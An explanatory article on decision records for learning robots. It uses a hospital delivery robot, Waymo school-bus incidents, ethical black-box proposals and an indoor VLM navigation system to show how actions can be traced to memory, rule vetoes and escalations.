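# Decision logging for learning robots: tracing actions to memory, rule vetoes and escalations

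## Learning robots and the reasons for recording each decision

A decision record is a stored account of how a robot arrived at one action: what information it had, what its components proposed, which of them changed or blocked the proposal, and what the robot did. These records matter most for robots that learn from experience, because such a robot can take the same action for different reasons, and its movements alone do not show which one applied.

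Suppose a nurse loads a hospital delivery robot with a tray of samples and tells it to go to the laboratory, Room 20. The robot drives to Room 12, stops at the door and marks the delivery as complete. Its motion log contains the goal coordinates, its position every tenth of a second, the wheel speeds, the distances its laser scanner measured and the time of arrival. An engineer can redraw the whole route from this log and will find nothing wrong with it, because the robot reached its goal of Room 12. The log doesn't record why Room 12 was the goal.

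Suppose the robot stores destinations from earlier trips, and the laboratory was in Room 12 for six weeks last spring during building work. Then the cause is an outdated memory. Somebody should correct the entry, look for other entries from the same weeks, and check whether any other robot received a copy.

But perhaps the memory was correct. The robot picked Room 20, and a safety rule blocked the trip because a cleaner had marked that corridor as closed and never removed the mark. The software then chose the nearest other room that accepts samples. In that case, erasing the memory would do harm. Somebody has to clear the mark from the map or make the robot wait after a block instead of picking another room.

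Or the robot could not choose between Room 12 and Room 20, so it asked the porters' desk, and a porter who remembered the spring arrangement typed 12. In that case the memory and the rules both worked, and the hospital needs to brief its porters or send such questions to someone in the laboratory.

The wheels turn the same way in all of these versions. A pause before the robot leaves might mean it called for help, but robots also pause when somebody is standing in front of them.

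Something similar happened on public roads in autumn 2025, when driverless cars operated by Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, stopped for school buses and then drove on before the buses had switched off their red lights or folded in their stop arms. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. The cars had a feature meant to stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. While a car waited, its software could classify it as holding up the bus and move it out of the way. Waymo changed the software so that this feature no longer took precedence over staying stopped, and by 17 November 2025 had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles.

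On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and then passed it with the stop arms still out. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car had asked a remote assistance agent in Michigan whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals, and the agent had replied "No". The board has not yet determined the probable cause. If the wrong answer did set the car moving, a correction to the priority-vehicle feature probably would not have stopped the car from passing the bus.

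A bystander would have seen much the same thing on both occasions. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the reported incidents had come after the fix. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency wants to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

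### The parts of a learning robot

Several components can determine what a learning robot does. One is the *learned policy*, a function that turns what the robot senses, and sometimes what it remembers, into an action. Engineers train this function rather than write it by hand. They give a training program many examples, or let the robot practise, and the program adjusts many numerical weights until the function's outputs are good enough.

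*Memory* here means stored past experience that the robot consults when it acts, as distinct from what training has fixed in its weights. The difference matters in practice because a technician can open a memory store and delete the entry that pairs "laboratory" with Room 12, but has no comparably simple way to delete one lesson from the weights.

A *rule layer* surrounds these components. It is a set of conditions that people wrote, such as keeping out of closed corridors and staying below walking speed near patients. A *veto* occurs when a rule stops or alters an action that another component proposed. The robot may also hand the decision to a person, like the porter, or to a larger model, which is called an *escalation*. The larger model is often a *vision-language model* (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. A component can also decline to decide, which is called an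 *abstention*, and another component may still make the decision.

A *decision cycle* is one pass from an instruction or observation to an action, a refusal or a request for help. The *decision path* is the ordered list of components that proposed, changed, blocked or approved the action in that cycle.

*A semantic autonomy framework for VLM-integrated indoor mobile robots* (Abaza, Staicu and Doicin, 2026) describes a working system with most of these parts, in which two wheeled robots take instructions in ordinary language and drive to a destination indoors. A fixed sequence of checks compares each instruction first with stored pairs of instructions and destinations, then with the places and objects on the robot's map. The instruction goes to a vision-language model (VLM) if the checks find no sufficiently clear match, if it excludes a place, or if it conflicts with the system's information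 about locations. Other software validates the VLM's answer before a conventional navigation program starts driving. The system learns which destination belongs to which instruction, but no learned policy controls the driving.

The researchers counted 216 decision cycles in their physical trials, and the fixed checks settled 112 of them without the model. Because this is close to half, somebody who knew only where the robot had gone could have guessed whether the model was involved with little better than chance accuracy. The fixed checks also made a mistake in a separate test, which used 28 instructions that the developers had kept sealed. The system reached an acceptable outcome 17 times, and the fixed checks decided five of the 28 cases alone, making a wrong selection in one.

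The system also treats choosing a destination, completing the drive and confirming the place on arrival as separate events, which is why the hospital robot's log looked clean. Navigation software starts work once it has a goal, and it counts a perfect drive to the wrong room as a success.

### Why learning makes the cause harder to find

The usual safeguard for fixed software is to check it before anyone relies on it. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) discusses such checks for machines that must follow ethical rules. If developers choose explicit rules before they build the system, and those rules stay the same during use, the system can be verified in advance. Even a parameter that the system learns later has a clear function in such a design, so a verifier can check that it will not override the more general principles.

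A robot with a memory weakens this safeguard even if nobody changes its program. In the system that Abaza and colleagues built, when a VLM repeatedly sends the same instruction to the same destination, the pair can pass a test of frequency and consistency and become a stored association, which the robot later uses without consulting the model. This step, called *promotion*, changes what the robot does without any retraining. The researchers note that promotion shows only that the model's answers were stable, not that they were correct. A model that made the same mistake every time could pass. The researchers also deliberately installed one promoted association on the second robot, which then used it. A mistaken association could be transferred the same way. If a hospital approved such a robot in March, by June the robot would be acting on associations that nobody had examined in March, under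 the same version number.

A rule can also begin to fire in the wrong situations because its inputs have changed, even if the rule itself has not. According to the recall report, the Waymo feature for priority vehicles caused trouble only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. The cars then sometimes concluded that they were impeding a bus when they should have stayed put. The report does not state whether a learned model made the predictions, but the rule's inputs changed either way. In a robot that learns, such changes are routine.

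The other difficulty is that a learned policy contains no statement of the reasons for its actions. In a hand-written program, an engineer can usually find the line of code responsible for an action. If the robot went to its charger, for example, the engineer can find the line that sends it there when the battery falls below 20 per cent, and check that the battery was at 18. A learned policy produces its output by multiplying and adding a very large number of weights. No single weight represents "the laboratory has moved", and no branch in the code corresponds to the robot believing it.

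A policy whose weights no longer change is as fixed as any other program. An engineer can rerun it on the recorded inputs, hold any random element constant, and expect the same action. This helps confirm that the record and the software belong together, but the engineer still has to find out which of the inputs made the difference.

### From the flight recorder to the ethical black box

The idea of fitting a machine with a recorder for investigators comes from aviation. According to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), "black box" was Royal Air Force slang for navigational instruments in the late 1940s and came to mean flight data recorders only from the mid-1960s. Larger aircraft began carrying these recorders in 1958. The first ones recorded little more than the time, navigation data, the positions of the aircraft's control surfaces and the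 pilot's movements of the controls. Modern ones record more than a thousand parameters, including autopilot settings.

In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal status. They argued that investigators would need it to discover how and why a robot had caused an accident, that accountability depends on discovering this, and that the public is unlikely to trust robots without this kind of transparency. In a footnote to a later paper, *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) explained that they call the box ethical because it would be unethical not to have one.

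The same paper describes an invented case in which a neighbour finds an elderly woman on the floor of her flat, with her care robot wandering nearby. The robot should have called for help but did not. Without a recorder and a process for investigating, her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what went wrong, and even the manufacturer might not be able to find out. Accident investigators ask what happened, why it happened, and what has to change to prevent a recurrence. A motion log can show a good deal of what happened, but it is much less useful for explaining why.

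Aviation investigators can partly fill this gap by interviewing people, since a pilot who survives can explain why she pushed the stick forward. A robot has no pilot to interview, which is a good reason for its recorder to cover more than sensors and motors, as the later proposals recommend. The 2020 paper lists the high-level decisions of the robot's AI among the data to store. The 2022 paper, which contains a draft open standard for the device, recommends recording the robot's decisions, "ideally with the reasons" for them.

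In the draft standard, however, the field for a decision and its reason is optional, so a manufacturer could comply fully and still build a recorder that logs no decisions. The fields for motors, cameras and touch sensors are also optional, presumably because robots differ so much in their equipment.

### Log, record and explanation

The word "log" is therefore too broad. A *sensor and motor log* records what the cameras and scanners detected, the commands the controller sent to the wheels, and how the wheels moved.

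A *decision record* covers one decision cycle, and the robot's software writes it during that cycle. It contains the inputs, the proposed action, the decision path, the evidence, the final action and the outcome. For the hospital robot, an entry might show that the robot proposed Room 20, that the closed-corridor rule blocked it because of a mark dated 3 May, and that the fallback procedure chose Room 12. An engineer reading that entry would know to check the map first.

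An *after-the-fact explanation* is an answer that a person or program writes when somebody later asks why the robot did what it did. An explanation written from the decision record can be a readable version of that record, but one written from only the motion log and general knowledge of the robot is a guess. For example, a language model given only the hospital robot's motion log and a floor plan might reply that Room 12 was the nearest room that accepts samples. That could be true, but the robot went there because the porter typed 12.

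Winfield and colleagues want the ethical black box to be passive, with data flowing only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect behaviour. They also hope that a robot could use its recorder to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?". They note that the robot would then have to read its own black box, which breaks the one-way rule. A separate program that reads a copy of the record would probably avoid the problem.

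### What makes a decision record worth keeping

Before relying on a decision record, people still need to know whether it gives the right cause for the decision and whether they can use it.

The first is harder than it looks, because a record can mislead even when every entry is accurate. For example, an entry stating that the robot retrieved a certain memory can be true even if the memory made no difference. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, put simulated robots in the same present situation after two different pasts. In one task, changing the memory changed the action in every pair of trials, but the robot reliably made the choice that each past called for in only 20 of 64 pairs.

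The second question concerns the people who read the record afterwards, such as a ward manager, a maintenance engineer or an accident investigator. They may face thousands of entries a day, or codes that only the manufacturer can interpret, and they will usually have other evidence to consider as well. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a mock accident in which volunteer investigators had to weigh black-box data alongside witness testimony. A correct record that nobody can interpret is about as useful to the hospital as the motion log. A readable record that names the wrong cause may be worse, because a technician who trusts it will delete a good memory and leave the cleaner's mark on the map.

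## What a decision record contains

To decide what belongs in a decision record, it helps to follow one decision cycle from the instruction to the result and list the information available to the robot's software at each point. Much of this information is later changed or deleted. For example, by the time an engineer opens the map, a cleaner may have removed the mark that closed a corridor, and the robot may have learned a different destination for "laboratory".

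Abaza and colleagues' indoor robots are a good example because the researchers published the exact order of the checks and counted how many decisions each check settled. They call the system the *Semantic Autonomy Stack* and tested it on one floor of a university building in Bucharest.

### The order of checks

The map of that floor has 24 numbered places and 18 labelled objects. When an instruction arrives, a workstation that serves both robots fetches an image from the robot's camera, then searches the instruction for words of negation or exclusion, such as "not". It sends any instruction that contains one directly to the VLM. It runs all others through seven checks in a fixed order and stops at the first check that produces a destination. The 216 cycles of the physical trials divide as follows.

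| Check, in order | Cycles it settled |
|---|---|
| Stored association between an instruction and a destination | 39 |
| Number of a place | 18 |
| Name of a place | 17 |
| Identifier of an object | 8 |
| Description that fits one object best | 13 |
| Kind of object with only one candidate | 3 |
| Nearest object of a kind, if the instruction asks for that | 14 |
| None of these: the decision went to the VLM | 104 |

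A check can also produce a destination that contradicts a room named in the instruction. The software then passes the decision to the VLM, unless the operator gave a place number. The VLM receives the image, map, object list and instruction, and returns a place number with a short reason. Validation then confirms that the place exists and that the instruction did not exclude it.

The proportions would probably differ in another building. The researchers chose instructions to exercise particular parts of the system, and they produced the 39 cycles in the first row by repeating only five instructions.

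In this system, escalation means handing the decision to a vision-language model (VLM), so none of the 104 escalations went to a person. The VLM's answer led to an accepted destination in 68 of these cycles. In 22, the system ended by asking for clarification, which a person would have to supply, and in 14 it obtained no usable result.

### From the instruction to the outcome

An entry should begin with the cycle number, the time and the inputs. The inputs are the instruction in its original words, the robot's position, the sensor readings the software used and the current state of the map. The draft standard for an ethical black box by Winfield and colleagues requires two times, one from the recorder's clock and one from the robot's, since the clocks may disagree. Times alone may not be enough to put entries in order. In one of the standard's examples, a "Run" command has the same time stamp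 as a "Halt" command eight entries earlier, probably because of a copying error. A running cycle number would let a reader recover the order.

A decision record needs one field for the inputs the software had available and another for the evidence that the deciding component consulted. The Semantic Autonomy Stack, for example, fetches a camera image in every cycle, including the 112 cycles it settled without the VLM, but its seven checks never use that image. A reader who found the image attached to an entry could easily assume that the robot had used it.

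The record also gives the version of everything that can change the result: the program, the learned policy or VLM, the rules, the map and the memory. The Semantic Autonomy Stack logs most of these at each start-up. It identifies the map and the list of objects by a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Memory needs its own version number because its contents can differ between start-ups. In one early development session, nine start-ups loaded three stored associations and one loaded none. The logs from that period also lack the exact program version, so the researchers keep them as a historical record and do not use them to judge the finished system.

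The record format also has versions. All 214 start-up entries from the final trials have two fields for the format version, one set to 2.1 and the other to 2.2. The entries don't show how the two numbers relate, so the researchers kept both rather than guess.

The software should store the proposed action in a separate field from the final one, in the form in which it arrived. Abaza and colleagues fed invented VLM answers to their software and found that it accepted "true" where it expected a place number. Python treats "true" as equal to 1, so in all 14 tests the software issued a command to drive to place 1, which the researchers intercepted. None of the 91 VLM answers on record from the physical trials had this fault. If one did, an entry with only the interpreted value would look like an ordinary choice of place 1.

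It also helps to record the alternatives the robot considered and the conditions under which it would have chosen them, as Temel (2026) proposes in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*. In one of Temel's simulated warehouse scenes, a robot stops for a worker 1.5 metres away. The entry lists the distance and a collision risk of 0.70 as the reason, and adds that the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away. An engineer who reads this knows to check the distance measurement first.

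*CoreSense* (Li, 2026) has the most detailed scheme here for evidence. It describes software that decides whether a robot's memories and observations are good enough to act on. The scheme breaks every piece of evidence into claims with seven parts: subject, value, source, time, scope, weight, and a pointer to where the claim came from. The pointer supplies the claim's *provenance*, the chain from a stored fact back to the events behind it.

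In the hospital, the subject would be the state of the corridor and the value would be "closed". The source would be the cleaner's tablet, the time 3 May, and the scope all delivery robots on that floor. If the robot acts on this claim on 14 May, a reader can see that the claim is eleven days old and came from a person, not from the robot's own camera. An entry with only "corridor closed" would omit both facts.

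The record should then list each rule with its result. A rule can approve the action, change it, block it, or never run, and the last result is easy to omit. In the Semantic Autonomy Stack, when a place name settles an instruction, the software skips the four checks that follow. If the record leaves their fields empty, a reader cannot tell whether those checks found nothing or never ran. The researchers note that their counts show which check settled each instruction first, and that a later check might still find a destination if that one were removed.

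Many robots apparently record much less than this about their rules, though the evidence here is one developer's experience. *The accountability gap in ROS2*, a post on the Open Robotics forum, discusses safety layers built with ROS 2, a widely used collection of robot software. Most of the safety layers the developer has seen can stop a robot or cap its speed, but they produce no signed record of the planning software's original command and what the safety layer changed it to.

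The final action is the command that goes to the wheels or the arm. The record should also identify the component or person that made the final choice, using a traceable detail such as a rule number, a model version, or the role of the person on duty. The draft standard has a single decision field for a four-digit code and an optional reason, and each manufacturer or operator defines the codes. Its sample entry has the code 0020 and the reason "obstacle detected". Only a comment beside the sample explains that the robot was turning left to avoid something on its right. An investigator without the manufacturer's list of codes would have to work out the turn from the wheel positions.

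The outcome is usually known minutes after the rest of the record, and it rarely fits in one field. The Semantic Autonomy Stack has separate entries for choice, drive and confirmation, and one test shows why this is useful. In eight trials, Abaza and colleagues sent robots to a fire extinguisher, which they had removed in four of them. The robots reached the right place every time, and the check on the camera image was positive when the extinguisher was there and negative when it was not. With a single field for success, the software would have had to record the four trials without the extinguisher as successes, even though the object was missing, or as failures, even though the robot had driven to the right place.

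For some destinations, the software confirms arrival only by comparing the robot's estimated position with the map. All 23 of these checks were positive, which is evidence that the robot arrived but doesn't show that anything in particular was there. The record covers 226 cycles, including ten from start-up tests. The system attempted no confirmation in 61 of the 226, and it logs these under a separate status so that readers don't mistake them for failed checks.

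### Why the record holds a path

A single action can involve memory, a veto and an escalation, so giving each decision only one of these labels would be simpler but incomplete. In the following invented entry for the hospital robot, the three possible causes from the opening example are stages of one decision.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Cycle and time | No. 4118, 14 May, 10:42:07 |
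| Inputs | "Take these samples to the laboratory"; robot in bay 3; map as of 10:41 |
| Versions | Program 2.6; memory 31; rules 12 |
| Proposed action | Drive to Room 20 |
| Evidence | Memory entry 417, "laboratory" = Room 20, from 23 deliveries since 2 April |
| Rules checked | Battery: approved. Closed corridor: blocked, because of a cleaner's mark dated 3 May |
| Escalation | To a person, porters' desk, 10:42:09. Reply at 10:43:30: "Room 12" |
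| Rules checked again | Battery: approved. Closed corridor: approved |
| Final action | Drive to Room 12 |
| Decided by | Porter on duty |
| Decision path | Memory proposed Room 20; closed-corridor rule blocked it; porter chose Room 12; rules approved Room 12 |
| Outcome | Arrived 10:47:52. Laboratory sign not found. Delivery not confirmed |

Each of the simple labels would lead to a poor repair. If the label were "memory", a technician might delete entry 417, which was correct. If it were "veto", somebody would clear the cleaner's mark but not update the porters. If it were "escalation", the hospital would brief the porters, but the next robot would still stop at the same mark and ask the same question. The path shows that the memory was correct and that the mark and the porters' information both need attention.

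The three labels also leave out many decisions. In the physical trials of the Semantic Autonomy Stack, 73 of the 216 cycles ended with a fixed lookup, such as one for a place name or an object identifier. Those decisions involved no learned memory, no blocked proposal and no handover, so about a third of the record would have no label. Other robots act on the fresh output of a learned policy many times a second, or on a direct human command, as in the draft standard's example of a user typing "Halt" to override the robot.

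An accurate label can still be misleading if it records only how a run ended. Abaza and colleagues labelled 14 runs "vlm_failed", meaning that each ended with a VLM answer the software could not use. In 13 of them, the robot never set off. In the other, it drove, missed its goal and requested a new decision before the VLM failed. An engineer looking for navigation problems would have no reason to check a run with that label. The researchers found it by checking every cycle of every run for a drive command.

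The label "clarification_requested" has a similar weakness. The software applies it both when the VLM explicitly returns no destination and when the VLM's answer lacks the destination field. The first case may indicate an unclear instruction, and the second a faulty answer. A separate flag distinguishes them, but a monthly count of the labels would add them together.

Recorded paths would also reveal patterns across entries. The exclusion check sent at least 39 instructions to the VLM during the trials, and 22 of these ended in a request for clarification. There were only 22 such requests in the whole campaign, so every one must have come from an instruction containing a word such as "not". Someone who counted only final labels would know that the robots asked for help 22 times, but not what kind of instruction led them to ask.

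The order of the entries also matters, because an unordered list would not show which component determined the final choice. In the Semantic Autonomy Stack, a stored association may fail to match. The name of a place may then supply a destination, which the conflict check may reject because the instruction named another room. The VLM then chooses a destination, and the final check approves it.

### Decisions that lead to no movement

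Suppose the hospital robot receives the instruction, finds the corridor closed and stays in its bay. Its motion log for the next hour looks the same as if it had nothing to deliver. The samples are late, but the log contains no event to investigate.

*Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) argues that if a software agent's log gets an entry only when the agent acts, the log will contain no refusals. The paper, an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, calls for an entry when every decision is made and for refusals to be protected as carefully as approvals. It also calls for an entry at the start of any state that a reader may need to know about. Otherwise, if the robot asks the porters' desk at 10:42 and nobody has replied by noon, the record may contain nothing about the wait until it ends.

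B also recommends that every record show whether the component that made the decision can enforce it. The hospital's closed-corridor rule might control the wheels directly or only send advice to the navigation software. In the second case, an entry that reads "blocked" does not establish that the robot stayed where it was, so a reader would have to check it against the motion log.

The Semantic Autonomy Stack records decisions that end in a request for clarification or without a usable result, but it keeps less information about them. The 22 requests and 14 cycles without a usable result make up one in six of the 216 decisions. The system did not keep the camera image from before the decision for any of these 36, and for the 22 requests it also did not keep the VLM's original wording or stated reason. When the researchers wanted to give the same inputs to other models, they could use only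 the 68 cycles in which the first VLM had led to an accepted destination. They therefore could not test whether another model would have handled the instructions on which the first one failed.

This is probably common, since programmers tend to save data when the robot is about to act. Saving the inputs before the first check runs would be better.

### Three sets of fields

The Semantic Autonomy Stack, the draft standard and CoreSense have different purposes, and the differences show in what their designers chose to record.

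| Field | Semantic Autonomy Stack | Draft ethical black box | CoreSense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Instruction; image in some cycles | Sensor readings and typed commands, all optional | Hash of the input |
| Versions | Program, model, map, objects and settings, at start-up | Recorder's version required, robot's optional | Hash of the configuration |
| Proposed action | Yes | No field | Not among the listed fields |
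| Evidence | Check that settled the choice | Free-text reason, optional | Past episodes and selected claims |
| Rules | Result of validation | No field | Reason codes |
| Final action | Accepted destination | Decision code, optional | Proceed, look again, abstain or escalate |
| Outcome | Drive and confirmation, separately | Actual motor positions, optional | None |

The draft standard is strongest at recording movement. It has fields for motors, batteries, gyroscopes, microphones and cameras, and it suggests logging motor and sensor values every two seconds and camera images every ten. Because these entries are logged at fixed intervals rather than at each decision, a decision may fall between two of them. An investigator then has to assume that the last image resembles what the robot saw when it decided. The standard also has no dedicated field for a blocked proposal. A manufacturer could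 record one in the fields left free for its own use, but another manufacturer's software would not be able to interpret it.

Li's record is strongest on evidence, but it contains no outcome because CoreSense only recommends whether to go ahead and never commands a robot. The record includes a hash of the input, which can confirm that a file is the one the software used. The file can't be rebuilt from the hash, so somebody has to keep the original.

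The Semantic Autonomy Stack covers the path and the outcome better than the other two. It is weaker on what the robot perceived in each cycle.

A wider search found similar gaps. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) examined more than 25 formats for logging automated decisions, drawn from standards, industry and research. None included all the information the paper treats as necessary, such as a decision's context, logic, timing and any human override. This finding calls for some caution because the paper proposes its own format, which a gap would help justify. Still, a hospital that wants all the fields in the illustrated entry would probably have to combine several existing formats.

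### What a completeness score measures

Li reports 100 per cent *audit completeness*, meaning that every decision by the full system had an entry with identifiers for its query, configuration, evidence, reason and output. Li established this by *schema validation*, in which a program compares each entry with a list of required fields. The result is useful because it rules out missing entries and blank fields in those tests, but the program does not check whether the fields' contents are correct. If the hospital robot wrote "reason: 7" after every trip, the entries would pass as long as the schema accepted a number there.

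The check also does not show that the list included enough fields. Li wrote the software, the benchmark and the definition of a complete entry, and acknowledges that building both the system and its tests creates a risk of bias.

Temel reports a more ambitious measure called *decision reconstructability*. According to its definition, it measures whether an independent engineer can determine what the robot did, which alternatives it considered and why it preferred its choice. No engineer took part in the test. The formula multiplies three values, each of which is 1 if the log contains the item and 0 if it doesn't:

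reconstructability = (action present) × (alternatives present) × (rationale present)

A decision scores 1 only if all three items are there, so this is again a test of presence. Temel reports a score of 98.1 per cent over 500 simulated cycles, but also counts 23 records that were not fully reconstructable, which would make the score 95.4 per cent under the formula. The paper does not explain the difference. The score depends heavily on the failures that Temel built into the simulation, such as a 2 per cent chance of cutting a rationale short. It measures how often the simulated software lost part of an entry, but does not measure whether anybody could understand the entries that survived.

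A test closer to the purpose would start from readers' questions. *Brain API* (2026), which concerns software agents and not robots, does this with six questions, including whether the system admitted a request, which capability handled it, and whether a reader can work out the decision again from the record. An ordinary log with one proposal and one verdict was enough to answer two of the six. The paper's proposed fuller record was enough to answer all six, and the researchers could derive the choice again from the record alone in 10 out of 10 cases. They wrote both the questions and the format, so the perfect score is not surprising, and the ordinary log's result is more informative. Two of its four failures concerned alternatives, which such a log cannot contain because the checker only receives one proposal.

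Somebody has to think of the questions a decision record should help answer before the robot acts. In the sealed test of the Semantic Autonomy Stack, the fixed checks made one wrong selection, in response to the instruction "Where is the H sign?". The map had no such sign, so the robot should have asked for clarification, but it drove to place 23. The log showed which check had chosen the place. Abaza and colleagues think that this check matched the word "sign" to a stop sign that the robot's object detector had reported near there, because the stop sign appears in the data from the previous instruction. They cannot confirm this because the system did not save the exact list of objects for that cycle. Schema validation would have caught the omission only if somebody had already made the list a required field.

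## Tracing an action to stored experience

Before a robot acts on a stored experience, its software has to find an entry that fits the new situation and judge whether the fit is close enough. A reader of the log therefore needs the match score, the next-best entry and its score, the age of the chosen entry, and the events it came from, as well as the entry's number. The two scores show whether the match was clear or narrow. The age and the events help the reader judge whether the entry was still correct.

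### How the software finds an entry

The matching rule in the Semantic Autonomy Stack is simple enough to work by hand. Abaza and colleagues compare instructions by the words they share. The software first strips out punctuation, accents and a list of 116 common words, which leaves a set of content words. If T is the set for the new instruction and e is the set for a stored one, their similarity is

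J = |T ∩ e| / |T ∪ e|

The numerator is the number of words that appear in both sets, and the denominator is the number of different words in the two sets together. J is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they have no words in common.

Several stored instructions may lead to the same place, so each destination gets the score of its best match. The software accepts the top destination if it scores at least 0.75 and leads the next destination by at least 0.10. Otherwise this check abstains and the instruction goes to the next check.

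Suppose the hospital robot used this rule and had two stored instructions. One is "Take the urgent blood samples to the laboratory", which leads to Room 20. The other is "Take samples to the laboratory", which dates from the building work and leads to Room 12. The software ignores "the", "to", "for" and "these".

A nurse types "Urgent blood samples for the laboratory", which has four content words. The Room 20 entry contains all four and adds "take", so J = 4/5 = 0.80. The Room 12 entry shares only "samples" and "laboratory" with the request, and the two have five different words between them, so J = 2/5 = 0.40. The top score is above 0.75 and the lead is 0.40, so the robot drives to Room 20.

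Another nurse types "Take blood samples to the laboratory". The Room 20 entry again contains all four words and adds one, for a score of 0.80. The Room 12 entry contains three of the four and adds none, so J = 3/4 = 0.75. Both scores reach the threshold, but the check abstains because the lead is only 0.05.

| New instruction | Room 20 | Room 12 | Lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Urgent blood samples for the laboratory" | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Room 20 |
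| "Take blood samples to the laboratory" | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | Abstain |
| "Take these samples to the laboratory" | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | Room 12 |

The last row has a perfect score even though the room is wrong, because the score measures only how similar the words are. An outdated entry can therefore match as well as a current one. A date beside the entry would give the reader a reason to doubt it. The abstention is also worth recording in full, because it shows that the memory contains two different rooms for the laboratory. A technician who noticed that in April could have removed the old entry before any samples went to the wrong room.

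For each stored association, the memory file that the Semantic Autonomy Stack loads contains the destination, the number of times the system observed the association and one example instruction. The file does not include the dates of those observations, so anyone who needs them has to check the logs.

Memory can also influence a decision without any match. The same file contains summaries of earlier visits and recurring scenes, which the software puts in the VLM's prompt. A decision that the record attributes to the VLM may therefore depend on stored experience, so the record should include the text that went into the prompt.

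### Matches near the threshold

The physical trials provide very little evidence about whether 0.75 is a good threshold or 0.10 a good required lead. All 39 accepted matches scored exactly 1, because the researchers were repeating stored instructions, and the best rejected match scored 0.625, so any threshold between those values would have produced the same decisions. The required lead made no difference either, since every accepted destination with a rival was at least 0.80 ahead of it.

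Abaza and colleagues therefore wrote 47 instructions that fall close to the limits, labelled each one with the right destination or with "abstain", and then ran them through the matcher without a robot or a VLM.

| Kind of instruction | Right destination | Wrong destination | Abstained, should have matched | Abstained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words (16) | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
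| Similar words, different meaning (15) | 0 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Two destinations close together (16) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| All (47) | 14 | 11 | 9 | 13 |

The matcher accepted 25 instructions and was wrong about 11 of them. This isn't an error rate for everyday use, because the first author chose difficult cases on purpose and could see the similarity scores while writing the instructions. The last group also relied on invented associations. The rule recovered most of the rephrased instructions, but it also wrongly accepted most of those that looked similar and meant something else.

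The weakness comes from reducing a sentence to a set of words. If the hospital's software also ignored "from", then "Take the samples from the laboratory" would be reduced to the same three words as the old Room 12 entry and score 1, even though the nurse wants the samples taken somewhere else. A reader who saw only the score would have no reason to look further, but the mistake is obvious when the two original sentences appear side by side.

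Changing the threshold mostly trades one kind of error for another. At 0.60, which the researchers had used during development, the matcher accepted four more matches correctly and four more wrongly. A rule that accepted only identical instructions accepted nothing in this test, because the researchers had left out exact repeats.

Four of the instructions had a lead of exactly 0.10, which should have been enough, but the matcher abstained on all of them. Computers store most decimal fractions approximately, so in Python 0.9 − 0.8 gives 0.09999999999999998. A record that rounded this to 0.10 would appear to contradict the rule. Storing the word counts, such as 9 of 10 and 8 of 10, and letting the reader do the subtraction would be safer.

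In another offline test, the researchers ran five instructions that the memory covered, three times each, with and without the system's stored associations. With the associations, the system reached the stored destination in all 15 runs and never called the VLM. Without them, it reached that destination in 11 of 15 runs and called the VLM in 12, and the typical decision took about seven seconds instead of a fraction of a millisecond.

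The perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the test counted the stored destination as the right answer and nobody had checked those destinations independently. In the four disagreements, which came from two of the instructions, either the VLM or the memory was wrong, and the scores cannot show which. On the other 33 instructions in the comparison, switching the associations off did not change how many the system got right. Determining whether a particular entry caused a particular action requires separate tests.

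### When many events become one fact

So far, each entry has paired an instruction with a destination. Robots can also combine many events into one general fact, a step called *consolidation*. This makes memory quicker to use but harder to trace, because the robot acts on the general fact, while the reasons for it are in the original events.

*Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to trace a robot's actions to stored experience using fixed rules. The robot adds every event to a log that it never edits. At intervals, a program reads the new events, groups them by skill, object and surroundings, counts successes and failures, and writes one row per group into a separate table of facts. The program that plans the robot's actions can read the table but can't change it.

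The researchers give the example of a robot that has trouble picking up glass cups. After a week of attempts, the table contains a row recommending a grip force of 25 newtons for glass cups, with a confidence of 0.83 from 15 observations. They write that a reviewer who wants to know why the figure is 25 can trace the row back to the events behind it.

The published example is hard to trace this way because its text and figure disagree. The text describes three failures at 15 newtons and twelve successes at 25, for a total of 15 attempts. The figure shows three failures at 5 newtons, one at 15, and twelve successes at 25, which adds up to 16, but its row lists 15. This is probably a drafting error, but in a real record a reader would have to find out whether the software had dropped an event or counted one wrongly.

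The paper gives no formula for the confidence of 0.83, only the principle that confidence should rise with the number of observations and fall when results vary. Three possible calculations give different values. The plain success rate is 12/15, or 0.80, and the success rate at 25 newtons alone is 1. In a later test, the researchers adjust success rates towards 0.5 as if there had been ten extra observations. The usual formula for that adjustment gives (12 + 5)/(15 + 10), or 0.68.

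The example doesn't explain how the program arrived at 25 newtons. The paper says the program calculates an average for each group, but the average force over all 15 attempts in the text is 23 newtons, so the program must have used only the successful attempts or some other kind of average. A complete trail back to the events must therefore include the exact rule that turned them into a fact. Qin and colleagues store the rule's version number in every row, which helps if somebody has also kept the code for that version.

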